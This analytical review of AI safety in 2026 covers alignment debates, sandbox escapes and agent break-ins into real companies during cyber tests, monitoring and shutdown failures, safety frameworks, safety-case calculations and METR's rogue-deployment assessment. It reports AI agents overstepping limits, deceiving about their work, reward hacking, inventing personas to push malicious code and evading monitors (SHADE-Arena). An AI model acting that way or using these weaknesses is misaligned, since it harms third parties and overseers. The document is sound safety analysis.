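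The study counts the single agent's choice as correct, but a program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score at enormous cost. The scores therefore measure caution more than good judgment. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. Still, a company can appoint a safety lead by changing the models' instructions, without retraining, so it could use this remedy on a new model from the first day.

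### Whether alignment is on course

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gave a fairly hopeful assessment in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). For Barak, the best news was that alignment kept improving after models had arguably outgrown reliable human supervision. More capable models were also better aligned on several measures, including how well they followed their specifications. He saw no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use models to monitor other models.

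Barak thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and that more work is needed to reduce dishonesty and reward hacking and to make models more resistant to attacks. Barak expects progress to come from many rounds of experiments and from finding ways to use more computing power to improve alignment. AI could assist with this research, but Barak rejects the idea that today's models are aligned well enough to take it over.

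Højmark and colleagues make a strong case that training models to act as intended will get harder. They expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more RL and models understand their situation better. A reward-seeking model would do well in tests but fail where oversight is missing, flawed or powerless. Safety training might teach it what graders like without changing what it pursues. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* goes further and describes how such motives could cause humans to lose power altogether, though it calls the analysis speculative.

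One objection to the argument for scheming is that current training rewards results over short periods, so it would rarely reward a secret long-term plan. A commenter on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* concludes that the argument supports "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed". The objection is sound for now, but it gets weaker as companies train models on longer tasks.

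Rising scores on alignment tests are compatible with both Barak's view and that of Højmark and colleagues, because a reward-seeking model would also learn to pass the tests. If the trend Barak describes continues, models should behave about as well without oversight as with it, and should keep reporting misconduct by other copies of themselves. But Højmark and colleagues expect the difference between supervised and unsupervised behaviour to grow with RL. Developers could look for this by repeating the contrastive test on each new model, before and after safety training. If models consistently sided less with the grader after safety training over several generations, that would be good evidence for Barak's view.

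### How far the methods carry over

The main reason to expect alignment training to work on stronger models is its record so far. Companies have used broadly the same methods on several generations of models, and measured alignment has mostly improved. But each generation was only somewhat more capable than the last, and developers could correct faults before training the next one. The record is therefore better evidence about the next model than about AGI.

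There is also evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the situations used in training. Samyani and Jozdien repeated an OpenAI experiment that used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Training the open model GPT-OSS-20B this way improved its behaviour in subjects left out of the training and made it harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it a bad character. The effect was much weaker in other models, perhaps because the training data were not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve. Improvement in new subjects does not show that good behaviour would hold up in a much more capable model, and better scores could also come from a better understanding of what graders reward.

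The most direct evidence about overseeing models far more capable than their judges comes from the oversight games, in which even debate succeeded only about half the time at a 400-point gap. Developers can keep the gap smaller by using the newest trustworthy model as the overseer, but they first have to establish that it is trustworthy. The contrastive test might help them do that, although it is laborious. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 altered copies of each version of o3 for the coding tests alone, after extensive work on the documents. They are also unsure whether the method will work on future models, which might notice that someone has planted the beliefs.

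## Containment and supervision of AI agents inside companies

Developers can't yet verify that training has given a model the right goals, so they also try to limit the harm it could do if its goals are wrong. They use containment to restrict what the model can reach, and supervision to watch what it does and stop it when necessary. Both matter most inside a company, where staff use models before anyone has finished testing them. In 2026 these protections failed at several organisations, and AI agents broke into the systems of real companies.

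### How companies contain and supervise agents

An AI agent usually works in a sandbox, a computing environment separated from the company's other systems. Engineers can also cut the sandbox off from the internet, so an agent practising cyberattacks can reach only the practice machines. Isolation is a natural first layer of defence because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the agent's goals or noticing what it is doing.

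Many agents can't do their jobs in complete isolation. An agent that repairs a company's code, for example, needs access to that code. Engineers can still limit its permissions, so that it can edit one project but can't copy the model's weights. *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

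Companies also record what agents do and, often, their written reasoning. Automated monitors, many of them AI models, check these records and pass suspicious cases to people. Some monitors check an action before the agent carries it out, which can prevent harm, while others review the record later and can only limit the harm or help prevent a repeat.

People could not review all these records by themselves. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in 2026 for signs of unintended internet access, the first automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them. One person reading a flagged transcript every minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to finish, so Claude did the second round of review as well.

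The last protection is the ability to halt a job. A misbehaving agent keeps running for as long as it takes to detect the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision, and a fast off switch shortens only the final step.

### Hugging Face and the search that followed

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the attackers were its own models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the models had been taking an internal test of their cyber abilities and left the test environment to cheat on it. They reached Hugging Face's production systems, and it later emerged that they had also breached a second company.

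OpenAI had isolated the test environment, but the isolation failed because of a flaw nobody knew about. The company had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Developers often switch off the filters in such tests to measure what the model itself can do, which leaves only isolation and monitoring to prevent harm.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. A fourth came to light in August. All four happened during practice break-ins against fictional targets, which Anthropic regularly runs before a release, partly to decide which safeguards a model needs.

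An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines online, and neither company noticed. The prompts also did not state which systems Claude was allowed to attack, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

| Model | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
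| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public source of Python software | The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | The model took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | The model stopped once it recognised that the target was real |
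| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no worse than the other three |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and identified the first three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations that it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. The fourth incident dated from January and was found about seven months later. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. Without OpenAI's disclosure, all four incidents might have stayed unknown for longer.

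### Meta, Google and the AI Security Institute

Meta and Google have confirmed similar events, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Models from four leading developers have now entered real companies' systems during tests, so the problem is not limited to one company's procedures.

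The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* describes an incident that occurred while AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks, with an existing one. Seven models made 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out what the models could do under the conditions a real attacker would have. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time.

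In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

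AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, so the agents had been active for up to three days.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run out of 35. By comparison, the first three Anthropic incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. These rates come from very different conditions. AISI's agents all had open internet access and a very hard task, and some found and used material left by an earlier agent, so their runs were not independent. Still, the comparison suggests that a very low rate across all of a company's tests can hide a high rate in a particular kind of test.

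Faulty tasks may have contributed. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### The evidence that the models discounted

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they kept describing the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. On 9 September, after a longer investigation, the company changed its mind. It now judges that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were reckless, meaning willing to cause harm in order to finish a narrow task.

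The strongest evidence that a sincere mistake doesn't fully explain the incident comes from experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Researchers also restarted the model partway through the incident and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer evidence should have made more difference if the model had only been mistaken.

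The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. When researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model stopped the attack on its own, which Anthropic at first found encouraging. But it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

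Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, especially those a model can only complete by cheating, contributed to what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked systems outside its sandbox, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This shows that such training can cause the behaviour, but Anthropic found no single root cause in the case of Mythos 5.

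In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet. The trend at OpenAI seems to be the opposite. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Companies therefore can't assume that their next model will be better aligned, and so easier to contain.

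### Pauses and repairs

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while using smaller runs to check its safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. The company also promised stronger sandboxes, tighter network isolation and fewer privileges for its systems.

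About a month later, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment. This time, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown then failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the agent, a figure also reported in Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

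Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI has stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually attack the containment so that engineers can fix the weaknesses the models find. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

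OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system fails, so a breakdown like the one in September should no longer leave an agent running. If the alert had still come 15 minutes after the breach and the decision to intervene had been immediate, this system would have stopped the September agent within 16 minutes. Detection would have taken nearly all of that time, so any further large improvement has to come from better monitoring.

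Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations, and it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier to catch attempts to leave a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards now have to verify that the environment is isolated before each evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable and tell the model what is off limits.

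AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming them, it tightened control of internet access, added monitoring of evaluations while they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The changes took about two months, which was most of the time between two of Anthropic's recent releases.

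Some evidence suggests that the new monitoring helps. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases of misbehaviour by an internal model, its updated system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones it missed to be low-severity. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents, but its new monitors for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worries the company most. All these tests used known incidents, which are easier to prepare for than new ones.

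Findings from outside the companies are less reassuring. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that AI agents are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than AISI had expected.

### Unused measures and lasting limits

In most of the 2026 failures that the organisations have described in detail, the protections that were missing or didn't work were ones engineers already knew how to build. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. AISI could have restricted internet access, as it already did in all its other evaluations. OpenAI's September agent kept running because an existing shutdown system didn't work, and the Australian guidance recommends testing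 such systems in advance. Anthropic had its first new measures in place within about a month, so a lack of development time does not explain why they were missing before.

The organisations seem to have relied on outdated judgements about the risks their models posed. AISI had considered open internet access acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort in April and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Alan Chan of GovAI says that companies often run internal models before much safety testing and without internal safeguards. If models improve faster, these judgements will go out of date sooner, and a company that waits for an incident before revising them will be working with a more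 dangerous model when the incident happens.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI had isolated that test. Sandboxes are software and can have undiscovered flaws. The models that most need containing are also the best at finding those flaws, but developers can use the same models to search for them first. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's models found weaknesses in its containment. This improves containment, but a search by today's model is weak evidence that its successor will find nothing.

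Isolation also has drawbacks that better engineering can reduce but probably not remove. A test without internet access may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model, which is why AISI allowed access. Agents that do a company's research need its code and computers, and become less useful as their permissions shrink. The more research a company hands over to agents, the more it will have to rely on monitoring them instead of isolating them.

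Monitoring is the weaker of the two protections. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. The malicious package from Mythos 5, for example, could have kept running on other people's computers after the agent was stopped, until PyPI's own security system removed it.

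Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what they had done. Its containment therefore failed against models that were reckless but not working against Anthropic. Companies can fix the known faults now, which should prevent most repeats of those incidents. These fixes provide much less protection against a more capable model that deliberately tries to evade its supervisors, and no company has yet shown that its containment would hold against such a model.

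## Safety frameworks and safety cases

Tests, risk estimates, safeguards and containment all leave some doubt about a model's safety, but its developer must still decide whether to train it further, let staff use it or release it. Companies use two kinds of document to make these decisions. A safety framework is a set of rules, published in advance, about which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of capability. A safety case is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular use of a particular model is acceptably safe.

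### How a threshold leads to a decision

A framework consists mainly of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, describes one or more levels of it (the thresholds) and lists the safeguards it will require at each. Testers assess every new model against the thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold, someone with authority decides whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

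Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At a Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

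Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after several evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This finding triggered the requirement for stronger safeguards.

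OpenAI also introduced closer monitoring that summer. Classifiers sample every token (a short piece of text) that a model processes, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring takes roughly 20% more computing power, and that OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol.

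If-then rules only help if the company judges the model's capability correctly. OpenAI was not running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One mistake in testing can disable every safeguard that depends on the result. A company can reduce the danger by setting its thresholds well below the level at which it expects harm, but it then has to apply safeguards to some models that don't need them.

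### One threshold at three companies

The most important threshold for rapid development is the automation of AI research, because a model that crosses it could speed up progress towards all the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define this threshold differently. The table gives Anthropic's definition from 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

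| Company | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the rate of progress |
| OpenAI (Critical level) | AI matches a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| Google DeepMind (two levels) | AI has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates; or AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

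A company whose research ran three times as fast as before, making a year's progress in four months, would be over Anthropic's threshold. It would be under OpenAI's speed threshold, which requires a year's progress in about ten weeks, although it might meet OpenAI's other criterion. It could fall on either side of Google DeepMind's threshold, because Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially". The baselines also differ, since Anthropic compares with the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much and OpenAI compares with 2024. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is close to Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's speed threshold.

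OpenAI's speed criterion would also give a late warning. A company that waited three months to confirm a fivefold acceleration would by then have made as much progress as it previously made in 15 months. The criterion about a superhuman research scientist could give an earlier warning, but it would require testing research judgment, which is one of the hardest abilities to test.

Even a simple threshold can be hard to word clearly. In April 2026, Anthropic published a clearer definition of its threshold for doubling the rate of progress after readers found the original wording unclear.

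On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a rule that doesn't depend on measuring acceleration. The company will not use any model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei as saying that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one and gives people more time to study it. The rule is easy to apply and to check, at least for someone inside the company. But Amodei describes 14 days as much shorter than the 60 days or more discussed in the same post, and METR needed eleven weeks just to study the acceleration.

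### Rules that changed under pressure

If-then rules were originally meant to make companies prepare. If a company has promised not to go ahead with a certain kind of model until it has a certain safeguard, it has a strong reason to start building the safeguard early. This works only as long as the company expects to keep the promise.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the stronger safeguards in place and a follow-up assessment had found them sufficient. The policy already allowed an exception if Anthropic could not implement the safeguards immediately. In that case, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could.

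Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, changed the basic design by separating what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Much of the older if-then structure moved into the recommendations, partly because a single company may be unable to meet the highest requirements, such as protecting its model weights from the most capable states. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Its main instruments are a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for the company's safety work, and Risk Reports. The policy also provides for external review of the Risk Reports.

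GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the transparency that the Roadmap and Risk Reports add, though both still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. I find this honesty reassuring only because of the Risk Reports. Without them, outsiders would have very little to hold Anthropic to, because it can revise its goal.

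OpenAI has also changed its rules. Since April 2025, its framework has let the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building, and began to rewrite it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices meet Californian and European rules. It applies to models in public use, but to internal models only in some cases where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

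### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' commitments against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. It was 54%, three times the median.

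| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy existing practice from each other or from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer. In risk analysis, even combining the best practices of all twelve would score only 39%, which suggests that the problem is partly a lack of scientific knowledge.

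Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. For loss of control, they mostly described research directions instead of mitigations. Many commitments contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. Because California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, vague commitments also carry less legal risk than precise ones.

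The scores measure what companies wrote down, and companies may do more or less than that. The criteria follow an earlier proposal from SaferAI, where the study's team worked, so a company with a different but sound approach could lose points. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Since the study, Anthropic has replaced its policy and OpenAI has added reviews. These changes would probably raise both companies' governance scores more than their risk tolerance scores.

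### Building a small safety case

A framework tells a company which safeguards to use, but not whether they are enough for the model at hand. A safety case is meant to answer that. Suppose a company wants its programmers to use a new model as a coding agent for eight weeks, and claims that the chance of the model copying its own weights out of the company in that time is at most 1 in 1,000. The case might rest on four sub-claims, with invented figures:

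| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| There is at most a 10% chance that the model will try | No attempt in 2,300 audit sessions | Staff will run many more sessions, and the model may have recognised the audit |
| If it tries, the sandbox will hold nine times in ten | Testers told the model to escape 100 times, and it succeeded four times | Testers may have missed a better attack |
| If it leaves the sandbox, monitors will stop it nine times in ten | Monitors caught 97 of 100 planted attempts | Real attempts may be harder to spot |
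| The sandbox and monitors are switched on and working | Records of the settings and a test of the shutdown system | The records may be wrong or out of date |

If all four hold, the risk is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

which just meets the claim. A critic can now say exactly where the argument is weak. Someone who expects the model to try at least once would replace the first 0.1 with 1, and the risk would rise to at least 1%. Someone else might point out that an attempt clever enough to defeat the sandbox is probably also hard for the monitors to catch.

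The fourth sub-claim looks like a formality, but it can dominate the result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is false, and that neither the sandbox nor the monitors would then do anything. The total risk becomes

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

or six times the limit. Several of the 2026 incidents, including Anthropic's, were failures of just this kind.

### Unable, prevented or trusted

Joshua Clymer and colleagues classified the main arguments for such cases in 2024. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that control measures would prevent it, or that the model can be trusted not to try. For much more powerful systems, they added a fourth argument, in which the developer defers to AI advisers that have proved credible. In the example above, the first sub-claim is a trust argument, and the second and third are control arguments. It has no inability argument,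 because models already pass many tests of the skills needed for self-copying.

Until recently, companies and assessors relied heavily on the argument that models were unable to cause serious harm. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review by miclchen, gives the example of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR judged that model safe in certain respects mainly because its time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes was far too short for it to automate AI research or survive on its own. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was already more than four times as long, which weakens the argument, and saturated tests weaken it further.

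The safety case then depends more on the other arguments. Let q be the chance that a model can cause the harm, and f the chance that a model that can cause it would try and would get past the safeguards. The risk is q × f, so keeping it to 1 in 1,000 requires f to be no more than 0.001/q. The last column applies the 3/n rule for 95% confidence.

| Chance that the model is able | Highest acceptable f | Clean trials needed to show it |
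|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 30 |
| 10% | 1% | 300 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 3,000 |

If the chance that a model is able to cause harm rises from 1% to 100%, control and trust must together fail 100 times less often to keep risk constant. Current evidence for control falls well short of that standard. In SHADE-Arena, Anthropic's test of whether a model can finish a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Opus 4.6 evaded detection 18% of the time, and 46% of the time when it could reason in a fully hidden scratchpad. At the 18% rate, the other safeguards and the model's own trustworthiness would have to prevent all but about 1 in 180 of the attempts that would get past the monitor. The model also mentioned the side task in its reasoning only 26% of the time, down from 74% for earlier models, so monitors that read reasoning may have less evidence to use.

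Trust is even harder to quantify. Anthropic reported moderate confidence that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, had no consistent dangerous goals. This is useful, but nobody could convert "moderate confidence" into a numerical failure rate, such as one in a thousand.

### OpenAI's reviews

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment.

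In November, OpenAI introduced safety cases into its process for managing frontier models, alongside the required reviews before staff use and before release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the three stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Each review must cover both the model and its safeguards. Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI adds outside testing and re-examines the alerts from internal use. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or withhold the model.

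The move from research to staff use needs more care than the other, because the model leaves its sandbox and gains access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk. It tests beforehand whether the model gets around restrictions and whether monitors can follow its reasoning, and it continues to monitor all use. But isolation now provides much less protection, so the case for staff use depends more on trust in the model, for which the evidence is weakest.

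On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had or had not done, and more inclined to proceed without permission. Neither problem involved crossing a capability threshold.

### Self-written cases, expiring evidence and the missing limit

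A company that writes its own safety case chooses the claim, the evidence and the threats to consider, and it loses money if the case fails. Defenders reply that a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge, as Anthropic's February risk report did for METR. Companies are also giving some critics inside access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Outside review can expose a bad argument, but OpenAI's leadership still makes the decision.

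The evidence also goes out of date, and at the current pace of releases the company in the example would have to repeat its audits, escape attempts and monitoring tests about five times a year. It can keep the structure of the case, including the four sub-claims, while checking the settings automatically and rerunning the other tests. It can also write down in advance what would invalidate the case, such as a new model or wider permissions. This approach works well for tests that take days but poorly for outside studies that take eleven weeks, and it fails if the new model makes possible a kind of attack that the old structure left out.

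The hardest problem is the lack of an agreed level of acceptable risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, an organisation following established risk management sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses anything. The figure of 1 in 1,000 in the example was arbitrary and is less strict than it sounds. If ten companies each ran six such eight-week periods a year, the annual chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%.

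Stelling and colleagues recommend that each company state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. A company can make some decisions without such a limit, as OpenAI did when it rejected a model that was worse than its predecessor. But requiring a model to be no worse than the last one assumes that the last one was safe enough, and this standard is too weak when each model can do more damage than the one before. Nobody could verify today that a company had stayed below its stated limit, but outsiders would notice if the company raised it.

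## Independent assessment of AI companies

A company that writes its own safety case also holds most of the evidence for and against it. Outsiders can check the safety case only as far as the company lets them. Companies have usually let outsiders test a single model shortly before its public release.

### What a test at release misses

In a January 2025 article in its *Updates*, METR argued that testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. A company's staff may have used a model for weeks before its release. If the company decides not to release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, there is no release to trigger a test.

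The risk from internal use also depends on things that a test of the model doesn't cover, such as what agents can access and how they are monitored. Suppose two companies run the same model. In one, each agent can edit a single project, and a monitor checks every action before it is carried out. In the other, agents have access to most of the company's computers, and somebody reads the logs a week later. A test of the model would give the same result at both companies, although the second faces much more risk.

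Assessors can examine the whole company at regular intervals instead of testing each model at release. They look at the most capable models in use on a given date, whether or not those models will ever be released publicly, and at how the company uses and monitors them. METR considers this much more promising than release testing for assessing misalignment risk.

Periodic assessments can also leave new models unexamined for months. If assessors came every six months and a company finished a new model every ten weeks, two or three models would arrive between visits. A model put into use just after a visit could work inside the company for almost six months before an outsider examined it. Tests at release are also still the better check on misuse by customers, so a company needs both periodic assessments and release tests.

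### The pilot of early 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial of the company-wide approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

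METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

The means were the agents' abilities, which were strong in long software projects and much weaker in strategy and stealth.

To assess motive, METR collected incidents from companies' published reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended and what the agent had done to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks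 of misbehaviour and staged demonstrations, which was sensible because models often recognise tests. As a result, however, the evidence on motive consists of incidents that somebody noticed.

Opportunity depended on the safeguards. The best models still needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR thought that monitoring this reasoning would probably work. The monitoring systems in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic got past some of its monitors with modest effort. But anyone monitoring the researcher's notes as they would a model's reasoning would have noticed the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for the models of the time to get past the monitors as the researcher had.

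Overall, METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. The first half of this finding is a weak claim, and METR did not attach a probability to it. The second half is more useful because it sets an upper bound on how bad a rogue deployment could have been. In its earlier assessments, METR needed more caveats to reach a similar conclusion.

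The incidents that companies disclosed that summer fit the finding about motive, since the models mostly broke into real systems to complete a test. They also show a weakness in the method, because assessors who rely on a company for information can't learn from it about incidents it has missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, before the pilot began, but Anthropic did not discover this until August.

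### What the companies could withhold

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. However, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public details METR could publish. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgment. The public report omits several details that supported its main claims and does not mention their removal.

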